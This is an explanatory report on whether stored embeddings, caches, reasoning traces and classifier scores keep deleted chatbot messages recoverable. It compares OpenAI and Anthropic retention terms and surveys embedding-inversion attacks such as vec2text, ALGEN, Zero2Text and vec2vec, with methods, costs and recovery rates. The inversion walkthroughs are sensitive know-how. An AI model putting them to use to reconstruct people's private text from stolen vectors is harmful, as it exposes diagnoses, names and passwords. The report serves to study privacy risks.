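# Do Stored Embeddings and Reasoning Traces Reveal Deleted Data?

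## What does an AI service keep, and what does "deleted" cover?

Derived data are records that an AI service computes from a text and stores separately. When a chatbot answers a question, its software turns the words into lists of numbers, generates intermediate text and assigns the message a safety score. Some of these data remain for days or years after the conversation ends, and deleting the text does not automatically delete them. The privacy a user gains from deletion therefore depends on which derived data remain and how much of the text someone could rebuild from them.

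Providers have reasons to keep such records. Reusing stored calculations saves computing time, a searchable index lets a chatbot find earlier conversations, and logs help providers work out who misused a model and how. A service that erased every trace of a conversation as soon as it ended would be very hard to audit.

### The records one message leaves

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot on its website. The chatbot searches the pharmacy's medicine leaflets, then writes its answer using a large language model. The pharmacy rents the model from an AI company through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A customer types, "I take lithium for bipolar disorder. Can I use ibuprofen for my knee?" The question is sensible, because ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, but it also reveals a psychiatric diagnosis.

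The plainest record is the raw text. The pharmacy saves it in the customer's chat history. The AI company may save it as well, in an abuse-monitoring log, which is a provider's record of prompts, responses and classifier outputs for detecting misuse. (A prompt is everything the model receives: here the pharmacy's instructions, the leaflets and the question.)

To find the right leaflet, the chatbot needs an embedding of the customer's question. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text, and a separate model called the encoder computes it. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings lists that point in similar directions, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A leaflet headed "Painkillers and mood stabilisers" can therefore be close to the customer's question even though the two share almost no words. The search needs the question's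 embedding only briefly, but many chatbots, including the pharmacy's, also store past messages in the index, often called a vector store, so that they can find them again.

The language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of a long one. The customer's question comes to between fifteen and twenty tokens. Each token passes through a stack of layers, which are blocks of arithmetic whose fixed numbers, the model's weights, come from training. For each token position, every layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called the activation or hidden state. It combines information about the token with information about the tokens before it, so the activation at "knee" can also reflect "lithium". In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, one token yields 131,072 numbers, and a question of twenty tokens yields over 2.6 million, compared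 with 69 characters in the question itself. The hardware ordinarily overwrites activations as soon as the calculation has moved on, but an operator can save them for research or monitoring.

While generating its reply, the model refers back to earlier tokens using two more vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value. The software computes them by multiplying the token's activation by two fixed matrices. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on this one, and the value is what they draw. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so a service can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. OpenAI keeps such a cache between requests. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the model reuses the saved keys and values and processes only what follows. The cache holds the key and value tensors (arrays of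 numbers), not the tokens themselves.

On OpenAI's recent models, a prompt must have at least 1,024 tokens to be cached. The customer's question is far shorter than that, but the pharmacy's instructions and leaflets come before it in the prompt and can easily bring the total over the threshold. By default, the cached portion runs to the end of the latest user message, so it includes the question. A developer can exclude the question by ending the cached portion before it.

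Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out its answer. For the pharmacy's customer, the trace might repeat the diagnosis and discuss ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys and paracetamol as an alternative. OpenAI says these traces run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Its API customers can request a summary but can't see the raw trace, which the model can reuse in later turns of the conversation. If the pharmacy used the API with storage turned off, OpenAI would return the trace in encrypted form, and the pharmacy's software would send it back with the next request. The pharmacy would then hold a record about its own customer that it could not read.

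A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and a classifier score is its estimate of how well an input fits one of them, such as 0.04 for "self-harm". Most classifiers take the text as input, while a probe is a small classifier that uses the AI model's activations instead. Both output a number or a label, which can stay in a log long after the input is deleted.

Lastly, companies periodically back up their stored data in case a disk fails or someone deletes the wrong thing. These backups may contain any of the other records that were saved at the time. Deleting an entry from the live database does not remove it from older backups, which stay unchanged until they expire or the company overwrites them.

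### What the deletion terms cover

In November 2026, OpenAI distinguished between two kinds of stored API data, abuse-monitoring logs and "application state", which is data that a feature needs to work. The logs may contain prompts, responses and material derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. How long it keeps application state depends on the feature. The main interface for generating answers stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, whereas a conversation object or a vector store remains until the developer deletes it. OpenAI removes a deleted vector store from its servers 30 days after the deletion.

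Encrypted key and value tensors may stay on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours. According to Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, the system moves the tensors to storage local to the graphics processors when memory is full. Developers can pay for a longer minimum lifetime in the cache, but OpenAI gives them no way to clear it manually.

If a customer asks the pharmacy to delete a conversation and the pharmacy removes it from its own chat history, copies of the question may still sit in the AI company's log for the rest of the 30 days and in the cache for the rest of the day. The embedding stays in the vector store until the pharmacy deletes it separately, which is easy to forget. If the pharmacy instead uses OpenAI only to compute the embeddings and keeps the index on its own servers, OpenAI stores no application state for them, although its 30-day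 log still applies. The pharmacy then decides how long to keep the embedding.

Different terms apply to people who use ChatGPT directly. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately and is removed from the company's systems within 30 days. Exceptions apply to chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, and to chats it keeps for security or legal obligations. Files saved to the user's Library remain after the user deletes the chat where they were uploaded. If the user deletes such a file too, backups may hold it for up to 30 more days. Under OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat also removes any data retained in it from connected apps such as Gmail, but disconnecting the app does not remove that data.

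Anthropic's consumer plans have the same 30-day limit for ordinary deletion. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted conversation disappears from the history immediately and from back-end storage within that time. If the company's automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, it keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic can therefore still have a score five years after deleting the text it was based on, when it could no longer check from its own records whether the classifier was right.

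If users let Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep the data in de-identified form in its training pipelines for a further period of up to five years. A chat that the user deletes will not be used to train future models, but it stays in training runs already under way and in models that have finished training. This promise covers how the data is used, and Anthropic does not state alongside it whether deleting a chat also deletes the de-identified copy. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company stores an entire conversation for up to five years if the user gives a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it may use flagged chats to train its safety team's models.

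These retention periods change. Anthropic once kept classification scores for seven years across all its products, whether or not anyone had flagged the chat, and kept feedback for ten years. The five-year training period took effect in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists no change to retention in the January and July 2026 revisions. The consumer periods given here are those of July 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents, detected another edit to the privacy policy on September 12, which added eleven sentences and modified two. OpenAI's documentation had the same wording on 30-day API logs in June 2026 as in November.

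Contracts can also change the defaults. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic overrode that term for its most capable models and set a retention period of 30 days (*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). It relaxed the rule in November. Enterprise customers can now keep the prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). Courts can override a company's retention terms with a preservation order, which requires it to keep data it would otherwise delete because the data may be evidence. OpenAI came under such an order when The New York Times demanded its users' chats.

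The table sets the standard terms against the records that the pharmacy's customer left behind.

| Record | OpenAI's API, November 2026 | Anthropic's consumer plans, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Logs up to 30 days; stored responses at least 30 days by default | Within 30 days of deletion; up to 2 years if flagged; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
| Embedding | In a vector store: until deleted, then 30 days | No mention |
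| KV cache | Up to 24 hours, encrypted | No mention |
| Activations | No mention | No mention |
| Reasoning trace | No mention of a period | No mention |
| Classifier score | In logs, up to 30 days | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| Backup | No mention | No mention |

Data that a company's terms don't mention isn't necessarily kept. A company that discards activations within a fraction of a second has little reason to publish a retention period for them. Broad words may also cover records that the terms don't list. Anthropic's commitment to delete a "conversation" could well include a reasoning trace or an embedding made from it, but the wording leaves this unclear. In these terms, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to a retention period for activations. For embeddings and caches, OpenAI commits to one for its API, but Anthropic's consumer terms give none.

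### Judging what a record gives away

How long a service keeps a record doesn't determine how much the record reveals. A score kept for seven years might reveal almost none of a question that a 24-hour cache contains in full. No one can call a leftover record harmless without knowing who holds it, what else that person has, and how much of the text they can recover.

The holder might be the pharmacy, the AI company, a thief who has copied the search index, or a court. Each has different information and access. A thief who has only a column of numbers has less to work with than an engineer at the company that produced them. Encryption that stops the thief may not stop the engineer, who may have the key.

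Besides the records themselves, the most useful thing for a holder of embeddings to have is the encoder. Anyone who can run it can embed a guess, such as "I take lithium", and measure how close the result is to the stolen embedding. A holder of activations or KV caches can do the same with the model weights, by rerunning the model on candidate texts and comparing the results. A holder without the encoder or the weights may still have sample texts paired with the records a service made from them, and can try to train a new model to recover text from records.

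Recovery can mean getting back the exact text, its gist, or one sensitive fact. Studies often report exact match, the share of texts that researchers reconstructed in full under a stated matching rule. That figure is useful but can mislead in both directions. The reconstruction "Is ibuprofen safe with my bipolar medication?" would fail exact match but still expose the customer's diagnosis. A reconstruction with every word right except "lithium" and "bipolar" would look nearly perfect but do her much less harm.

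The size of a stored item gives a rough upper limit on how much it can reveal. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals, has 101 possible values, so it cannot identify a particular sentence, but it can still disclose one fact, such as that a classifier found signs of self-harm. An embedding of 1,536 numbers, a common length, takes up 49,152 bits at 32 bits per number, while the customer's question takes up 552 bits as plain text. The embedding is therefore large enough to hold the question almost ninety times over. This does not prove that it contains the words, but its size does not rule that out.

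## How can a text be recovered from its embedding?

Embedding inversion is the reconstruction of a text from its embedding. Researchers have used it to recover texts of about 25 words, and under the most favourable conditions they recovered more than 90% of them exactly. No known formula reverses an encoder, so the best-known method generates a guess, embeds it with the same encoder, measures how far the result is from the stored embedding, and tries again.

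### Why there is room for the words

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so a text of 32 tokens carries at most about 32 × 15 = 480 bits. Real sentences carry far fewer, because most strings of tokens are gibberish and a reader can often predict the next word. GTR-base, an open encoder built for text search, turns a 32-token text into 768 numbers of 32 bits each. That makes 24,576 bits, about fifty times the 480-bit maximum.

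Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, write the same count as a general limit on the number of tokens L that a vector can hold:

L ≤ (d × b) / log₂ |V|

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, b the bits per entry and |V| the size of the vocabulary. For GTR-base the limit is about 1,640 tokens, or two to three printed pages.

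They also tested how much of that capacity is usable. For each text, they adjusted the numbers in a separate vector until an unmodified language model could reproduce the text from it. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens at 99% accuracy. When an encoder computes the vectors in the ordinary way, however, existing methods typically fit only about ten tokens into each one without loss.

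Encoders learn to place similar texts close together, not to store them, and they can lose information. Many average the token vectors into one, and different sets of vectors can have the same average. Another common step replaces every negative number with zero. If two texts had exactly the same embedding, no method could tell which was the original. John Morris, who led the development of the best-known inversion method, wrote in The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (2024) that such collisions never turned up in the experiments.

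Even if only one text fits an embedding, an attacker still has to find it. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible sequences of 32 tokens, far too many to try. A cryptographic hash, which websites store in place of a password, relies on there being too many possibilities to try. A guess with one wrong letter produces a completely different hash, so the attacker can't tell that it was close. Embeddings lack this protection because search requires similar texts to have similar embeddings. An attacker can therefore tell a close guess from a distant one.

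### From lists of words to sentences

Early attacks tried to recover a text's words but not their order. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) embedded 100,000 sentences from a collection of books with several encoders. They trained a separate model on other sentences and their embeddings to predict which words a sentence contained from its embedding. This required running the encoder, but not access to its weights. Across their attacks, they typically recovered between 50% and 70% of the words.

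The attacker's training texts didn't have to resemble the victim's closely. The attack was scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are right with the share of the true words that the attack finds. For ALBERT, the encoder that leaked most, F1 was 74 out of 100 when the training sentences came from the same book collection as the victim's, and 72 when they came from Wikipedia, with four times as many sentences. Song and Raghunathan left recovering exact sequences as an open problem.

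A list of words can miss what matters in a sentence. In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) pointed out that the set {Alice, likes, Bob} fits both "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice". When they reran the word-list attacks, the output was mostly words like "the" and "to", and it included fewer than 3% of the named entities, such as the names of people, places and organisations.

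Their own attack, GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack), produces whole sentences. It uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A language model converts each token into a vector before processing it, and GEIA puts the stolen embedding where the first of these vectors would go. If the embedding has the wrong length, one extra layer resizes it. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue from there with the original sentence. In symbols, training minimises

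−Σ log Pr(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where f(x) is the embedding of sentence x and wᵢ is its i-th token. The sum is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability, given the embedding and the tokens before it.

GEIA recovered around 40% of named entities in everyday chat and around 15% in text from Wikipedia, which contains many more rare names. In one example, the original question was about the population of Fresno in 2010, and most of the reconstructions had the right question but replaced the name with "the city". Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* and came within 1–2% of GEIA's published results. They got better results from the older word-list attacks than Li and colleagues had reported, so GEIA's lead over those attacks is probably smaller than it first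 appeared.

### How vec2text works

GEIA generates a sentence and stops. It never checks whether that sentence has the right embedding, although anyone who can run the encoder could check. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built their method, vec2text, around this check. They state the goal as

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e), taken over all texts x

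where e is the stolen embedding, φ is the encoder and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In words, x̂ is the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as e. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical.

Recovery starts with a model that generates a first guess at the text from the embedding alone. For GTR-base, Morris and colleagues trained this model on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens and paired with its embedding. On its own, the model usually gets the topic and some of the words, but in their main test it reproduced no text exactly.

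Next, the attacker runs the encoder on the guess to get a second embedding, ê. The difference vector, e − ê, gives the distance and direction from ê to the target embedding, e. A person can't interpret that direction because the individual numbers in an embedding have no agreed meaning, but a model can learn from millions of examples which changes of wording go with which differences.

That model, the corrector, takes four inputs: the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them, and the words of the guess. Since it works on sequences, small networks first turn each of the three vectors into 16 token-sized pieces, so a 32-token guess makes an input of 80 pieces. The corrector outputs a complete new text. Morris and colleagues collected the first model's guesses for the training passages and trained the corrector to produce the true passage in one step. During the attack,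 they applied it repeatedly to its own output.

The corrector's most probable suggestion isn't always the best one, so vec2text can also use beam search. It keeps a fixed number of candidate texts, generates the same number of corrections for each, embeds all the corrections and retains those closest to the target embedding. Morris and colleagues tried at most eight candidates, which requires up to 64 embeddings a round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds.

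The program accepts a new text only if its embedding is closer to the target than the previous round's. It stops after a set number of rounds, at most 50 in the tests. If the cosine similarity reaches exactly 1 before then, the attacker can be confident that the text is the original, provided that collisions are as rare as they seem.

In this invented example, an encoder outputs only three numbers. The stolen embedding is (0.60, 0.64, 0.48), and the text behind it is "Can I take ibuprofen with lithium?" All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

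| Round | Text | Its embedding | Cosine with target | Target minus embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can I take ibuprofen with food? | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 0.864 | (−0.20, 0.04, 0.48) |
| 2 | Is ibuprofen safe with lithium? | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.986 | (0.12, 0.00, −0.12) |
| 3 | Can I take ibuprofen with lithium? | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 1.000 | (0.00, 0.00, 0.00) |

The first guess scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.00 = 0.864. Its largest error is in the third number, which the corrector has learned to correct by changing the substance at the end of the sentence. Suppose the second round produces two texts, the one in the table and "Can I take aspirin with lithium?", whose embedding is (0.36, 0.48, 0.80). The aspirin version scores 0.907, less than the text in the table, so a search that keeps only the best candidate drops it. The third round fixes the wording, and the difference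 falls to zero.

One run in the paper took four rounds to recover a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and birthplace, with a cosine of 0.85. In the second round the cosine rose to 0.99, but the day and the town were still wrong, so a text can have a very high cosine and still be wrong in the details someone would want to know. By the third round only a comma was missing.

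The method's accuracy depends mostly on re-embedding its guesses. In one comparison without beam search, vec2text recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, against 4.2% for a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered. When Morris and colleagues started from random tokens, 20 rounds of correction still recovered 50.0% of the texts, compared with 51.6% from the trained model's guess. An attacker who can't query the encoder would therefore recover far fewer texts with this method, although later attacks need less access.

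### What vec2text recovered

In the best-known result, vec2text exactly recovered 92.0% of Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, the same kind and length of text it was trained on. The attack used 50 rounds and beam search on GTR-base embeddings. Without beam search, it exactly recovered 40.6% in the same number of rounds.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the tests with the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. The tests cover GTR-base and, on passages from web pages, text-embedding-ada-002, an encoder that OpenAI introduced in 2022.

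| Encoder | Text length | Exact match, 2023 | Exact match, 2025 reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 60.9% | 4.8% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8.0% | 8.1% |

The two figures in the middle row come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't show that the replication failed. Morris and colleagues trained one model for passages of up to 32 tokens and another for up to 128, and they released only the second. Seputis and colleagues had to use the 128-token model on the shorter passages, where it did badly. Both models they tested worked best near the text length they were trained for. An attacker who knows roughly how long the stolen texts are can train a model for that length.

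On GTR-base without beam search, the reproduction recovered 59.1% rather than the original 40.6%, so this result is less certain than the headline one. Seputis and colleagues also used the released models instead of training their own, so their work confirms that those models perform as described but doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Exact match fell from 60.9% to 8.0% when text length increased from 32 to 81 tokens. The embedding's size can't explain this drop, because text-embedding-ada-002 produces 1,536 numbers, which at 32 bits each is about forty times what 81 tokens need. Either the encoder discards detail in longer texts or the attack fails to extract it. The longer reconstructions still contained most of the right words, with an F1 score of 84. *Rep2Text* (2025) found a similar pattern in recovery from a single activation, where recovery of the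 wording declined faster than recovery of the topic as texts grew longer.

Text unlike the training data was also harder to recover. Morris and colleagues tried the attack on a standard collection of search datasets that it had not been trained on. It exactly recovered 66% of questions from the website Quora, which averaged only 16 tokens each. Its F1 score on news articles cut to 128 tokens was 51.5. The datasets differ in both length and subject, so these results don't separate the two effects.

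On several of them, the reproduction did worse than the original. It scored 58 rather than 81 on short news-related tweets, and 9 rather than 23 on biomedical articles. These are BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how many short runs of words two texts share. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original tests used versions of the model with more training, and they found that some had used as few as 90 texts. The original figures for unfamiliar text are therefore probably too high.

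The test on medical notes is the closest of these to the pharmacy's problem. Morris and colleagues used hospital notes from a research database, in which other researchers had replaced the removed patient names with fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. Although Vec2text was trained on Wikipedia, it recovered 89% of full names. It reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly, so counting only exact matches would miss most of the exposed names.

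The attack recovered detailed clinical terms such as "hypoxic" less well than everyday hospital words such as "arrived". It could also garble a name slightly, as when it turned "Arntson" into "Arpson". A drug name might therefore be harder to recover than the fact that someone is asking about a drug.

The model may fill gaps with likely phrases, so some of the recovered words could come from patterns of English it has learned rather than from the embedding. Passwords are a good test of this because many of them have little meaning to guess from. Seputis and colleagues embedded leaked passwords and ran the attack on 1,000 from each of three strength classes. Using text-embedding-ada-002, they recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "sandy13", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. With GTR-base they recovered none. Passwords that people paste into a chatbot can therefore be recovered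 from a vector store, at least with some encoders.

### Commercial encoders in November 2026

By 2026, GTR-base and text-embedding-ada-002 were old. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and retrained it for GTR-base as a comparison. They assumed an attacker who has the embeddings and can send texts to the encoder, as any paying customer can, but cannot access its weights.

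They trained the attack on about 8.8 million passages from web pages and tested it on five kinds of text, with 800 examples of each, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The five kinds were general instructions, reworded general instructions, health-related instructions, Wikipedia passages and short pieces of program code. The general and health-related instructions came from a public collection of prompts, and they used keywords such as "symptom" and "drug" to pick out the health-related ones. A language model did the rewording. The attack ran for at most five correction steps, without beam search. A reconstruction counted as an exact match even if it differed from the original in capitals or surrounding spaces.

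| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Reworded instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Program code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

On text-embedding-3-small, the attack reconstructed nearly half of the health-related prompts in full. Newer encoders don't appear to be safer by default. But the comparison isn't enough to rank the encoders, because Elaasar and Lopes trained the attack only once for each one, and a second run might have changed the order.

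The GTR-base column suggests that recovery rates could be higher. The same method on the same encoder recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages in 2023 but 9% in Elaasar and Lopes's test. The earlier test used beam search, training passages of the same length as the test texts, and ten times as many rounds. Elaasar and Lopes trained on passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on texts that were mostly much shorter, the mismatch that hurt the reproduction. They say that more training or searching could change the rates and that their results are not an upper bound.

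Another reason the health-related figure may overstate the attack's success is that many health prompts follow the same patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of". A model that has learned the pattern needs only the name of the disease from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with the embeddings removed or shuffled, so they can't say how much the model contributed from its own knowledge of such phrases. It can't have contributed everything, because without an embedding it would have no way to choose among hundreds of different questions.

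Rewording the general instructions without changing their meaning also lowered the match rate for all three encoders, perhaps because the new wording was less common. The poor results on code might also come from the training data, which consisted of web passages. A thief who wanted code could train on code, so the 9.8% result doesn't show that code embeddings are safe.

Reconstructions that failed the exact-match test often still revealed the subject. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults was reconstructed as a question about the symptoms and treatment of type 2 diabetes. Across all the prose, the reconstructions scored at least 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts word by word in context. A high score doesn't guarantee that the sensitive word survived, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure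 how often names, numbers or diagnoses did.

The cost is modest for a company or a criminal group, though not trivial for an individual. For text-embedding-3-small, training took about 13 hours for the first-guess model and 48 hours for the corrector on five high-end graphics processors, or roughly 300 processor-hours in total. An attacker needs to train only once per encoder, and many companies use the same few encoders, so the same models can be used against many victims. After training, recovering a batch of 800 texts took about 55 minutes on a single processor, or some four seconds each. Embedding the training texts adds little to the cost, which Morris and colleagues put at $35 for five million passages in 2023.

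The pharmacy customer's question would fit the test's length range and subject, since it has 69 characters and concerns health. Its chance of exact recovery is probably below 47.4%, because a sentence about lithium followed by a question about a knee is less predictable than a standard question about symptoms. The diagnosis alone might still be recovered, since the results for the hospital notes showed that a sensitive detail can be recovered far more often than the full text.

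All the texts in the 2026 study were in English, and its health-related prompts were not patient records. The study tested no defences, such as adding noise to the stored numbers, and left out recent open encoders. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers three of those encoders, Qwen3-Embedding, EmbeddingGemma and jina-embeddings-v3. It uses a different kind of inversion model and reports accuracies between 75% and 81%. These are not exact-match rates, so they can't be compared with the 47.4%, but they show that inversion is not limited to the encoders vec2text was built for.

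## What else does an attacker need, and do defences stop the recovery?

Vec2text, the attack that recovered whole sentences, requires sending millions of texts to the encoder. Newer attacks need much less access but recover less. An attacker can get rough paraphrases with a few known texts or a few thousand queries, but little more than a topic or a diagnosis from the stolen embeddings alone. Companies can make recovery harder by altering embeddings before storing them. The most common alteration, random noise, became much less effective once researchers built an attack that accounted for it.

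### A few texts the attacker already knows

A thief may already know what some of the stolen embeddings represent. The pharmacy's index holds public medicine leaflets as well as customers' messages. If the index labels the leaflets by title, the thief can pair each leaflet's text with its embedding.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, showed how to use such pairs. They took an encoder of their own and trained a language model to turn its embeddings back into text. This used 150,000 public texts, took three hours on one graphics processor and involved nothing from the victim. They then looked for a matrix W that converts the victim's embeddings into those their own encoder would have produced:

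E_V W ≈ E_A

Each row of E_V is a leaked embedding, and the same row of E_A is the attacker's embedding of the same text. The matrix with the smallest total squared error is

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

This is ordinary least squares, which a computer solves in one step. (If there are fewer pairs than numbers in an embedding, the inverse in the formula doesn't exist, so the attacker uses a generalised version, the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest matrix that fits.) The attacker can then multiply any other stolen embedding by W to get a vector that their language model can decode.

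Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The victim's encoder gives "I take lithium" the embedding (1, 0) and "My knee hurts" the embedding (0, 1). The attacker's encoder gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so W, which converts the victim's embeddings to the attacker's, is a quarter turn. W converts a stolen embedding of (0.6, 0.8), perhaps from a message about both subjects, to 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6).

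Chen and colleagues scored the results with Rouge-L, a 0-to-100 measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored 41 on two OpenAI encoders, text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-large. The language model scored 54 on its own encoder's embeddings, so ALGEN could hardly have scored higher than that. Most of the shortfall from 100 therefore came from decoding, and a better decoder might recover more. Vec2text scored below 20 when trained on the same number of pairs.

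ALGEN scored above 20 with only 30 pairs. With a single pair it scored about 10, which Chen and colleagues call a partly successful attack, but random vectors scored 7, so one pair reveals almost nothing. On text-embedding-ada-002 with 1,000 pairs, the F1 score for names, dates and numbers was 22 overall. For product names, which may include brands of medicine, it was 53.

An earlier method, the transfer attack, also works without querying the victim's encoder. The attacker trains a stand-in for the encoder on up to 8,000 leaked pairs and uses it to produce more training data. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), this raised Rouge-L from 5 to 10 on news articles unlike the training texts, and from 13 to 18 on a question-answering dataset. The reconstructions were still weak, even though the attack used more leaked pairs than ALGEN did.

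### Queries but no known texts

Anyone with an OpenAI account can make as many pairs as they can pay for by embedding their own texts, but those texts may differ from the victim's in subject and style. In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this difference by giving ALGEN 1,000 pairs made from general web text and using it on search passages and biomedical papers embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. ALGEN scored only 14 on each. Pairs made from the pharmacy's leaflets might work similarly poorly on its customers' chats.

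Zero2Text needs no pairs or training in advance. It builds the text one token at a time:

1. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 next tokens for each unfinished text.
2. The attacker's own encoder embeds the resulting fragments, and a matrix converts these embeddings into estimates of what the victim's encoder would produce.
3. The attacker sends only the most promising fragments to the victim's encoder and uses the true embeddings to refit the matrix.
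4. Each fragment gets a score that combines how probable the language model finds it with how close its embedding is to the stolen one. Closeness counts for more as the matrix becomes more accurate.
5. The ten best fragments go on to the next round, up to a limit of 32 tokens.

The matrix comes from the same kind of calculation as ALGEN's, but it converts in the opposite direction, from the attacker's space to the victim's. The calculation also includes a small penalty on large entries, which lets the attacker fit the matrix to very few examples.

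On text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text had a Rouge-L of 26 on both collections. In one reconstruction from an open encoder, it correctly named BACnet, a communication protocol for building equipment, and paraphrased the rest of the passage. Kim and colleagues do not report how many texts Zero2Text recovered exactly. Vec2text scored 8 in their comparison, but they trained it on 1,000 texts instead of its usual millions, so the result shows only that Zero2Text is better when training data is scarce.

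Each reconstruction took about 2,180 queries on average, which is practical for a thief who wants a few particular messages. An index of a million messages would require more than two billion queries, and training vec2text once would probably take fewer resources.

### Embeddings and nothing else

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who has a large collection of embeddings and knows only that they represent English text. The thief doesn't know which encoder made them and cannot run it. The paper's method, vec2vec, translates the embeddings into the space of an encoder the thief does have, without using any examples of the same text embedded by both encoders.

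This is possible because good encoders arrange texts in similar patterns, even though the numbers they produce differ. In almost any encoder's space, messages about lithium will be close to messages about bipolar disorder and far from messages about knee supports. Similarly, a person could line up two unlabelled maps of the same country by comparing the distances between towns.

Vec2vec uses small neural networks to convert each encoder's embeddings into a shared space and back out again. Training adjusts them to meet four conditions:

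- Another network, the discriminator, must be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own space must come back almost unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other encoder's space and back must also come back almost unchanged.
- Two embeddings must be about as similar after translation as they were before.

None of these conditions requires knowing the text behind any embedding. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million embeddings from each of two encoders, using different texts for each. When they translated unseen embeddings, the closest of 8,192 candidates was the correct counterpart 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the encoders. For one pair of encoders, they also trained vec2vec with fewer embeddings from the source encoder. The success rate was 81% with 50,000 embeddings but 1% with 10,000,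 so a small pharmacy's index might be too small for this attack.

To test what a translated embedding reveals, the researchers embedded a list of labels with the known encoder and checked which were closest to it. On 800 tweets covering 19 topics, the closest label was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets. Using the right encoder for both tweets and labels gave 24% to 34%, so translation lost almost no accuracy, but the labelling method itself was poor.

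The medical test used 8,192 hospital records and 2,673 disease descriptions. A record counted as a success if at least one of its ten closest descriptions was correct. When the two encoders came from different model families, vec2vec succeeded on 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and at least 76% with the right encoder. When the encoders were related, vec2vec succeeded on 36% to 90%, but untranslated embeddings did better in every case. An attacker would therefore do better to try a few common encoders before training a translator.

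Jha and colleagues also ran an existing inversion method on translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. A language model judged that the output revealed some information about as many as 80% of the emails, depending on the encoders. In one example, the original said that an expense report was ready for approval, and the reconstruction mentioned an "upcoming expense statement". This standard is much easier to meet than exact match, though a correct disease label would be enough to expose the pharmacy's customer.

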